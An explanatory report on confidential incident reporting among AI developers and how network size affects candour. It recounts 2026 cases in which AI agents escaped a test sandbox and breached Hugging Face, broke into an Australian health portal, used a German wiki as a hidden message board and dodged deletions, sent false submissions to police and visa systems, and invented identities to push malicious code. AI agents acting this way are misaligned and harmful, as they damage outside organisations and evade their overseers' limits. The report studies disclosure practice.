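# Confidential incident reporting and peer review among AI developers: how network size affects participation and candour

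## What developers share about failures, and how a sharing network is described

Confidential incident reporting among AI developers means telling other companies, or a neutral body, about an AI system's failures without publishing the account. In peer review, people from one organisation examine the systems or safety practices of another in the same industry. Neither practice began with AI. American pilots and air traffic controllers, for instance, have sent confidential reports of unsafe situations to NASA since 1976, under a programme that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for.

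AI developers started much later, in 2023, when a number of them promised the White House to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces the text of the promise, which covered trust and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Two schemes of very different sizes have followed. The smaller is a March 2025 agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes it in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The larger is still a proposal, backed by more than 120 organisations and described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Both schemes involve companies telling competitors about their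 own failures, and how readily a company does so may depend on how many competitors take part and how well it knows them.

### What a developer knows and others do not

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, tests each model before release and keeps the logs. Some of what it learns is about attacks. A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that the model was trained to refuse. Data poisoning is the planting of corrupted material in the data a model learns from. A rival that hears of a working attack can try it on its own model. Testing also reveals dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or break into computer networks.

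The last kind of knowledge concerns actions that nobody asked a model to take. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Neither the White House text nor the Forum's list of shareable information has a separate heading for such actions, although the Forum counts "model autonomy" among its capabilities of concern.

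Outsiders see little of what goes wrong at AI developers. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, point out that the organisation that runs an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) also controls the record of what the agent did, how that record is labelled and when it is disclosed. In September 2026 Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of internal cases, most of them unpublished and without known harm. OpenAI published six that month, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Even a frank company can leave out a good deal, because its own knowledge is incomplete. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two of its disclosed cases, and Anthropic's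 first search of its records missed one of four incidents.

### Sharing, reporting, response and peer review

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response by their timing, direction of information flow, purpose and participants. People often use the first two terms interchangeably. The Forum's scheme does not include peer review, but peer review can be described using the same four criteria.

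| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an event, within a set period | At once, while the event unfolds | By arrangement; no event needed |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies | From reviewer to reviewed, sometimes mutual |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair | Finding weaknesses that the owner missed |
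| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies, regulators, oversight bodies | The developer's own teams, affected parties | Staff of two organisations in one industry |

The visa applications incident could involve all four. Stopping the model and tracing what it had submitted counts as response, and Anthropic's notice to the government counts as reporting. Sharing would mean warning other developers that a model may look for a real website when a practice one fails, and peer review would mean having a rival's engineers inspect the test set-up.

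The term "reporting" has no settled meaning. The Forum uses it to mean notices to a government body, but a company can also report an event to an industry body, and can do so voluntarily. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "incident reporting" more broadly, to include near misses and threat intelligence, which the Forum would call sharing.

Keeping the terms apart matters in practice. The Forum argues that companies will limit what they tell a sharing group if telling it about a problem sets off a legal duty to report that problem. The Forum's members are the companies on which such duties would fall, so they may want the duties to be narrow. But Wei and Heim (2026) reach a similar view in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, based on a study of nine American industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare. They find that few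 schemes try both to learn from failures and to hold someone to account for them, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose voluntary accounts would teach the most.

### Why near misses matter

In the narrow sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or an attack on it, caused harm or broke a limit set by its operator. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim distinguish near misses by harm alone and count them as one kind of incident. The choice of definition affects how real cases are classified. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran agents with internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unsanctioned actions, which included inventing identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.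 The maintainer refused. This was a near miss if judged by harm alone, but an incident under the narrow definition because the agents had already broken a limit.

The usual argument for collecting near misses is that they are far more common than accidents, so an industry that learns only from accidents learns slowly and only after harm has been done. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82 per cent of reported safety events did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate has near misses occurring up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals and found no harm in 70.3 per cent and severe harm or death in 0.9 per cent. In all three cases, most of the events available to learn from hurt nobody.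 But the ratios differ so widely that they must depend heavily on what staff think is worth reporting, and nobody has established the ratio for AI.

Unlike an accident, a near miss also includes a safeguard that worked. Shrishak, who has pressed for voluntary, confidential and non-punitive near-miss reporting in AI, modelled on aviation, stresses the value of learning how someone prevented a serious incident. The Frontier Model Forum also prefers voluntary channels for near misses, arguing that a legal duty broad enough to cover them would bury the serious reports and discourage early warnings.

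Public databases cannot do this job because they depend on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. Volunteers submit material to the AI Incident Database, mostly articles they happen to have read, and human editors sort it. The database held 1,460 incidents when the paper appeared. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to classify clusters of news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The monitor treats related articles more than four days apart as possibly separate events, so one long story may be entered several times.

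The definitions of both databases allow for near misses, but an event must pass several filters before it is included. Mengesha and colleagues list them: someone has to detect the event, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. A near miss inside a laboratory usually goes undisclosed, since there is no victim to complain and no visible damage. As Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published." Even events that reach the press are recorded in little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that such databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort events into types, while the developer has the comprehensive data that an analyst could use to work out causes.

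### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

A developer may share information about a failure because it wants help or expects something in return. The Frontier Model Forum reports that information its members exchanged in the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms, though its brief gives no figures. Members can free ride on this kind of exchange by benefiting from others' reports without contributing their own.

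Developers also fear that a rival's accident will damage them all. The visa applications were one company's failure, but Hoefer records that the White House's new AI task force responded by telling AI developers in general to disclose incidents immediately. A developer therefore has some interest in warning its competitors to help them prevent accidents. But a company could also conclude from this episode that it should stay quiet, since Anthropic's own disclosure prompted the political response.

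Legal risk is the best documented reason for not reporting failures. Wei and Heim say that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their chief reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which leaves them less to share even with a trusted partner. Competition law is another concern, because rivals who meet to exchange information about their products can attract suspicion, and the Forum had to design its arrangements with antitrust rules in mind.

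Concern about reputation discourages individuals as well as firms from reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) summarises interviews with pilots in Greece, which found that fear of blame, stigma and damage to careers kept pilots silent. Trade secrets are a more specific problem for AI. A developer may have to describe a model's training data or methods to explain why it misbehaved, and Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to reveal these. Most of the evidence on why people don't report concerns individuals such as doctors and pilots, who fear their employers. Protections that reassure them may do little for a company worried about courts, customers and competitors.

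Designers of reporting schemes have some standard ways to address these fears. A custodian is a body that receives reports, protects their source and passes on the lessons. De-identification removes the details that would show who made a report. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests anonymisation, aggregation and access controls so that AI companies can share an incident without exposing proprietary information. A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made in good faith, or at least part of it, will not be used against the reporter.

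### Size and density

The size of a sharing network is the number of organisations that belong to it. Its density is the share of all possible pairs of members that exchange information directly. With *n* members there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each of the *n* members can pair with *n* − 1 others and this way of counting meets every pair twice. If *m* pairs actually exchange information, then

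density = *m* / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

The textbook chapter *Density* uses the example of a network of nine members, which has 36 possible pairs. Sixteen of those pairs have a tie, so the density is 16/36, or about 0.44.

The number of possible pairs of companies grows much faster than the number of members. A company that joins a group of six adds six possible pairs, while one that joins a group of 120 adds 120.

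| Members | Possible pairs | Links if everyone reports to one custodian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 120 |

Kadushin (2012) notes that small groups tend to be dense and large networks sparse. Suppose each company can maintain five close relationships. In a group of six, every company is connected to every other, and the density is 1. In a network of 120 where each member maintains five, there are 300 ties among 7,140 possible pairs, a density of about 0.04. Two members picked at random from the larger network almost certainly have no direct relationship, even though each company maintains as many relationships as it would in the group of six.

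A custodian avoids this problem because each member needs only one link, however large the network grows. Compared with direct exchange, a custodian requires more links for two members, the same number for three, and thousands fewer for 120. The density of direct exchange can then be zero even though every lesson reaches every member. Members must instead trust the custodian to keep the secret, and the de-identified report must not reveal who wrote it. Hiding the author is harder in a small group. A member of a six-company network who reads an anonymous report has five possible authors to consider, compared with 119 in a network of 120, though technical details may reduce that number.

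### Participation, candour and the trouble with counting reports

Participation means joining an arrangement and contributing to it, and the two need separate measures. The measure of joining is the share of eligible organisations that became members. This share can be low. Wei and Heim cite a confidential scheme for American railways, modelled on the one for pilots, that attracted only 23 of some 800 companies, or about 3 per cent. For contributing, one can count the members that sent at least one report in a year and check whether a few of them sent nearly all the reports.

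A better measure is the share of actual events that members report, but that requires knowing how many events occurred, which is only occasionally possible. For example, in the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. Where no full count exists, the overlap between independent lists may be used to estimate the total, as *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* suggests for air accidents. If one list holds 50 events and another holds 40, with 20 on both, the first list includes half of the events on the second. It therefore probably includes about half of all events, which puts the total near 100. The method fails when the lists share sources, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two AI databases probably do.

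Candour is how fully and how early a member reports what went wrong, including details that embarrass it. Two signs of candour are the delay between an event and its report, and which parts of the form people leave blank. In the English hospital data of Howell and colleagues, over 99 per cent of reports described what had happened, but only 16 per cent gave the type of staff member reporting. That field was optional, so people may have skipped it as much from haste as from caution.

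The number of reports is the easiest figure to get and the hardest to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues identify three quantities tangled up in it, and their relation can be written as a product:

reports = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported.

If a system is used a million times, fails once in every thousand uses, and 10 per cent of failures are reported, there will be 100 reports. If there are 200 the next year, use may have doubled, the failure rate may have doubled, or people may have become twice as willing to report, and the count alone cannot show which. Public attention also affects report counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that interest in AI inflates the number of incidents in the news-based database, while growing familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. Its authors suspect that under-reporting has a much larger effect. Confidential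 reporting is affected in a similar way. According to work cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, accidents in US commercial aviation predict later rises in voluntary reporting.

Hospitals offer the clearest evidence that a high count of incident reports need not mean danger. English acute hospitals submitted 66,931 reports in the three years from 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone, but they are very unlikely to have become dozens of times as dangerous. When Howell and colleagues compared hospitals, they found no significant relation between reporting rates and mortality. Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said that the hospital kept reports confidential (a correlation of 0.17) and somewhat lower where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak and cannot prove cause, but they are in the direction one would expect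 if report counts partly measure willingness to speak. The FAA says that reports to its own programme are very good for finding hazards, but that analysts should not generally use them to determine trends.

Counting the uneventful cases too removes much of the ambiguity. The UK institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 is a rate, about 8 per cent, because the testers knew the total number of runs and checked them all for problems.

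## The agent incidents of 2026: who found them, who was told and when

A series of disclosures between July and November 2026 revealed that AI agents under test or in training had acted against outside organisations without permission. The companies running the agents largely decided for themselves whom to tell and how soon. Whether or not any of the events met a legal threshold, they give some idea of how reporting works when nobody has arranged it in advance.

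The delay before the public hears of such an event has three parts:

event to publication = event to discovery + discovery to notice + notice to publication.

The table counts days from the start of each event, and dashes mark missing details. Discovery is when the organisation running the agent learned what the agent had done, and notice is when those affected were told. A long delay before discovery suggests weak monitoring. If notice then takes a long time, that is closer to a failure of candour, because the organisation already knows what happened.

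| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Those affected told | Made public | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model hacks three companies | May | – | – | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | 110 to 140 |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | May and August | – | – | October | About 5 months and 2 months |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | The wiki's moderator, 2 June, as spam; OpenAI, about 21 June | – | 4 September, by outside researchers | 103 |
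| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | 97 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July | – | – | 9 October | 83 |
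| Agents tested by Trajectory Labs probe Epoch AI's website | October, from about the 20th | Epoch AI | – | By 16 November, by both | At most 27 |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off certain safeguards and was running the models as agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out of that environment and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, might hold the answers to their test. They broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, gives these dates.

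Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, was the first to detect it. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible, so it could not alert the developer. It told users on 16 July, later the same week, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led staff to the test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the breach.

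In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own network. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the dates in the technical report fit Fortune's account.

OpenAI also had earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They took it offline and, the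 next day, told its supplier, JFrog, about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating, and that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The events of June and early July were near misses if judged by harm to outsiders, and a rival running similar tests could have learned from them. JFrog heard about the software flaw within a day, but news of the behaviour that had exposed it stayed inside OpenAI, where some people who needed to know were not told.

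After the breach, OpenAI invited in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, confined the inquiry to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR's 91-page report was still the most comprehensive account of the incident. Neither nonprofit is a rival developer, so this was not peer review as the term is used here, but a review by a rival would raise the same question of who decides what the reviewer may look at.

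### The Australian health statistics portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though the government later said the agent had not accessed any personal information. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, which must be a mistake for 18 June, the date in American time.

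Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. Agency staff first noticed it during a daily check of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

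The delay of 97 days therefore divides into at most 54 days to discovery, at least 29 from discovery to notice, and 14 from notice to publication. Albanese complained about how long OpenAI took and how it gave notice. The middle 29 days are hard to defend, because OpenAI's staff had already recorded the breach. But the Australian side was largely responsible for the last 14 days. The agency rated the breach as low in impact, and news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's chief information security officer also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Victims can also want an incident kept quiet, at least until they have fixed the vulnerability and prepared a response.

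OpenAI took less than a day to tell Hugging Face what it had learned, and about a month to tell Services Australia. One plausible reason is that OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face and had been in touch with it three days earlier, whereas it had no existing relationship with the Australian agency. A direct tie between two organisations should make this kind of difference. But the Hugging Face breach was also more serious and already public, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting.

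### Anthropic's false tip and visa applications

Two of Anthropic's disclosures involve false submissions to official bodies. The company had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on one of them. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the message was marked as spam and went no further. Anthropic published the case 83 days later, on 9 October, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

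The visa applications described in the previous section also became public only months later. Spam messages and incomplete applications do little visible damage, and the recipients may never realise that an AI model sent them. Such events are likely to become public only if the developer searches its own records and chooses to publish what it finds, so publication counts in Anthropic's favour here. It would count for more with the missing dates, because without them readers cannot tell how much of the delay came from finding the events and how much from deciding to disclose them.

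### Cases that outsiders found

OpenAI's agents also used a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers as a message board, although they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts, in which agents shared answers to their tasks and ways round their restrictions. The site's human moderator had noticed what looked like spam on 2 June. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator deleted pages by hand almost every evening for six weeks. The agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backups with names beginning "ZZZ".

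The posts stopped on 22 June. The researchers who reconstructed the episode believe that OpenAI staff had found out a day earlier and probably intervened. If so, OpenAI knew about the wiki for some 75 days before the researchers published on 4 September. The moderator spent the first five weeks of that period clearing up. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for future disclosures.

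Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, published more findings on 23 September, a day before Albanese spoke. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a search of a web security service's public records. It reports signs of agent activity going back to at least 6 March, and three attempted hacks of public data providers. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which the agent in the Medicare case had also targeted.

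A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added failed attempts on the US Department of Education and on Canada's national library and archives. The Canadian attempts dated from 28 May and 9 June, and the Canadian government received Transluce's report on 28 September, 123 days after the first. Transluce could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had linked to the company. Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July. An outsider can often see that an agent did something, but usually only the company running the agent can confirm whose it was.

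### Two reports on one event

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Trajectory Labs each gave an account of the October events at Epoch. Trajectory Labs was running a third-party evaluation, a test by someone other than the model's developer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated staff, without reaching private data. A second-hand Russian summary, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, dates the first serious one to 20 October and says that Epoch noticed the activity itself. It also says that the news site BleepingComputer covered both organisations' published reports on 16 November.

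That puts the delay at 27 days at most, among the shortest in the table. Unlike a single report, paired reports also let readers compare what the operator knew of its agents' instructions with what the target saw arriving. If either side leaves out something embarrassing, the other may well mention it. Epoch and Trajectory are small research organisations in the same field, and a large company dealing with a government may not be as open as they were.

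The UK AI Security Institute, whose July test is described in the previous section, acted similarly. According to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, the institute told GitHub, where its agents had deceived people, before publishing on 4 August. GitHub suspended the account an agent had created and worked with the institute to notify affected users.

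### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI kept its promise on 16 September by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to publish. The framework is voluntary. It sorts cases into three tracks with different time targets, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

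| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex; may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

The weakness is in the last row. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the Hugging Face breach would have gone into the slowest track. The Medicare breach presumably would have too, since it also involved a third party. So the fixed targets apply mainly to cases that stayed inside the company or did little outside it, and the framework would not have set a publication date for either of the two breaches that drew most criticism. Flexibility is defensible, because publishing before a victim has repaired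 its systems could invite further attacks. A separate deadline for telling the victim privately would meet that concern, but the published targets cover only public disclosure.

OpenAI released six cases with the framework, all of which predate it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates including 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, which are 114, 69 and 38 days before publication. Even the most recent case was published about 27 business days after discovery, more than twice the target for a minor investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one incident to October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. This looks like one of the cases discovered on 25 May. If it is, OpenAI took about seven months to find it and nearly four more to publish it.

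Meeting the new targets would therefore be a considerable change. OpenAI has also said it will publish cases before it has fully fixed the behaviour, and wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until then, its own senior safety staff decide which flagged cases deserve further investigation.

### Warnings between developers

OpenAI said it published its examples partly because they may help other developers find the same problems in their own models. Incidents at three other companies had already shown the need for such sharing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September Google confirmed, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its model had hacked three companies in May. The Associated Press timeline connects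 all three developers to one contractor, Irregular, which was running the tests. An Irregular spokesperson said the Meta case involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

When developers share a supplier, a private warning takes little effort and can prevent many problems. Google's cases came first, in May. If Google had understood them at the time and told the other two developers, those developers could have checked their own tests months earlier. Irregular was well placed to pass on such a warning because it already dealt with every company involved and could have described the fault without naming the customer that encountered it first. It was in effect a custodian, though nobody had given it that role.

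The Associated Press timeline mentions no private warning from one developer to another. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because a successful confidential warning would not appear in the press. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) links to a report of 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had secretly joined forces on AI safety, which may or may not include sharing accounts of particular failures. The private contacts on record were with victims, such as Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models had hacked, and with suppliers such as JFrog. An exchange of more than 120 organisations, proposed in response to the incidents, would also give rival developers a regular channel.

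### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can tell others only what its own staff are willing to raise. OpenAI's framework depends on employees flagging cases. Twenty-three days after publishing it, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

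The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had examined the Hugging Face breach. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

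Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers passed on and what the policies allowed. Even if the company was legitimately protecting its secrets, it may have left other staff unsure how much they are allowed to tell an outside evaluator, and people who are unsure tend to say less. Comparing the number of cases employees flagged each month before and after October would give some evidence of whether this happened.

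### The incidents that are missing

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but could not know, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. The same doubt applies to every comparison in this section, because the known cases are only those that somebody both found and disclosed, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the rest.

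Outside researchers can find only what public records preserve. The German wiki kept its old edits, so researchers could reconstruct the agents' messages after the moderator had deleted them. The agents also used sites that kept less, and the researchers could not recover some of those pages. OpenAI's prominence in the table does not prove that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents. After July, researchers had a reason to look for OpenAI's agents in particular, and many of the agents on the wiki had signed their posts with names that pointed to the company.

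The measured delays are probably also shorter than the true ones. If an incident in late October took as long to emerge as the Medicare breach, it would not become public until the end of January 2027, so the only recent events visible so far are those that were disclosed quickly. This may partly explain why the October events at Epoch AI compare so well with those of May and June.

The same gap affects incident rates. OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often misalignment occurs. Anthropic, however, said it had searched more than 141,000 test runs before its July disclosure. The three incidents it found amount to about one in 47,000 runs. If the fourth incident, which that search missed, came from the same runs, the rate rises to about one in 35,000.

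## What theory and experiments predict about group size

In most of the 2026 cases, the company that ran the agents decided alone whom to tell. A member of a sharing arrangement must also consider what the other members will do, because it receives their reports whether or not it sends its own. Social scientists call this a collective action problem and have argued since the 1960s about whether it gets worse as a group grows.

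### Olson's argument and the replies

The economist Mancur Olson made the pessimistic case about large groups supplying public goods in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Such goods can't be withheld from any member of the group once someone supplies them, so the supplier pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. In a small group, one member may want the good enough to pay for it alone. In a somewhat larger group, no member would do that, but each contribution still makes a noticeable difference. In a large group, nobody would notice one contribution more or less, so Olson expected rational members to give nothing unless something else rewarded or compelled them.

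The main reply came from the sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). They accept Olson's logic for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users. In their example, members of a university department can buy computer terminals for everyone to share, at $500 each. They calculate that one terminal improves the buyer's own access by a tenth in a department of 10 and by a hundredth in a department of 100. For a purchase to be worthwhile, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one.

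Few shared goods are like that. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and a report takes the same effort to write for five readers as for 119. With such goods, a member deciding whether to contribute has no reason to care how many others will benefit, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody willing. If each member is willing with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* members will act is

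1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In Oliver and Marwell's example, each member of a group has an independent 1 per cent chance of acting. The chance that at least one member acts is then about 10 per cent in a group of 10 and 63 per cent in a group of 100. The same calculation gives 6 per cent for a group of 6 and 70 per cent for a group of 120. Oliver and Marwell also note that a smaller proportion of households may ring the electricity company in a large blackout than in a small one, but the company still gets more calls.

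Differences between members help large groups further. Suppose a group needs $125 for some software and its members will give $5 each on average. If every member gives the same amount, it takes 25 of them. If the amounts vary with a standard deviation of $1, Oliver and Marwell calculate that the 20 most generous members are enough in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000, because a bigger group contains more exceptionally generous people. A few keen members could likewise sustain a large exchange of AI incident reports, even if most of the others sent nothing.

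All this assumes that at least one member finds the burden of contributing acceptable. If none does, the size of the group makes no difference. Besides the effort of writing, whoever files a confidential report runs the risk that the story gets out. That risk may well increase with the number of readers, which would make a report more like the terminals than the bridge.

### Experiments with groups of 4 to 100

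Economists test these ideas with a simple game. In each round, every player divides tokens between a private account, which pays only that player, and a group account, which pays all players equally. The key variable is the return, which is the amount each player gets from a token in the group account as a fraction of its value in the private account. If a token is worth 1 cent and the return is 0.30, a player who contributes a token loses 0.70 cents, whatever the others do, so players who care only about their own money should give nothing in a group of any size. Yet the same token pays out 1.2 cents in total to a group of 4, and 30 cents to a group of 100.

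People in experiments do contribute to shared goods, and a larger group does not by itself seem to discourage them. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. The larger groups did worse at funding the shared good when each member's return fell as the group grew, as happens when a shared good gets crowded. When the return stayed the same, group size had no significant effect.

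To test groups larger than ten, Isaac, Walker and Williams ran 87 new experiments for *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994), with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, players had 50 tokens to keep or give to the group. Because no laboratory could seat 100 people, most of the experiments ran each round over several days and rewarded students with extra course credit. When each token given returned 0.30 of a token to every member, the groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. When it returned 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. In two of the groups of 100, nearly 40 per cent of players gave nothing in the last round, while 15 to 20 per cent gave everything. Those who gave everything seem to resemble the few keen contributors Oliver and Marwell described.

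Only three groups of 100 played at each return, so the evidence for the largest size is limited. Playing for course credit may also have made students more generous, though three groups of 40 that played for cash gave even more. A more serious objection is that a return of 0.30 is very high for so large a group, whereas Olson worried that each member's share becomes tiny as a group grows.

In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues answered that objection by linking laboratories at four German universities. Their 5,160 participants played ten rounds for cash, receiving €1.20 each round. The table shows five of their combinations, with contributions as a share of the most players could have given.

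| Group size | Return to each member per euro given | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
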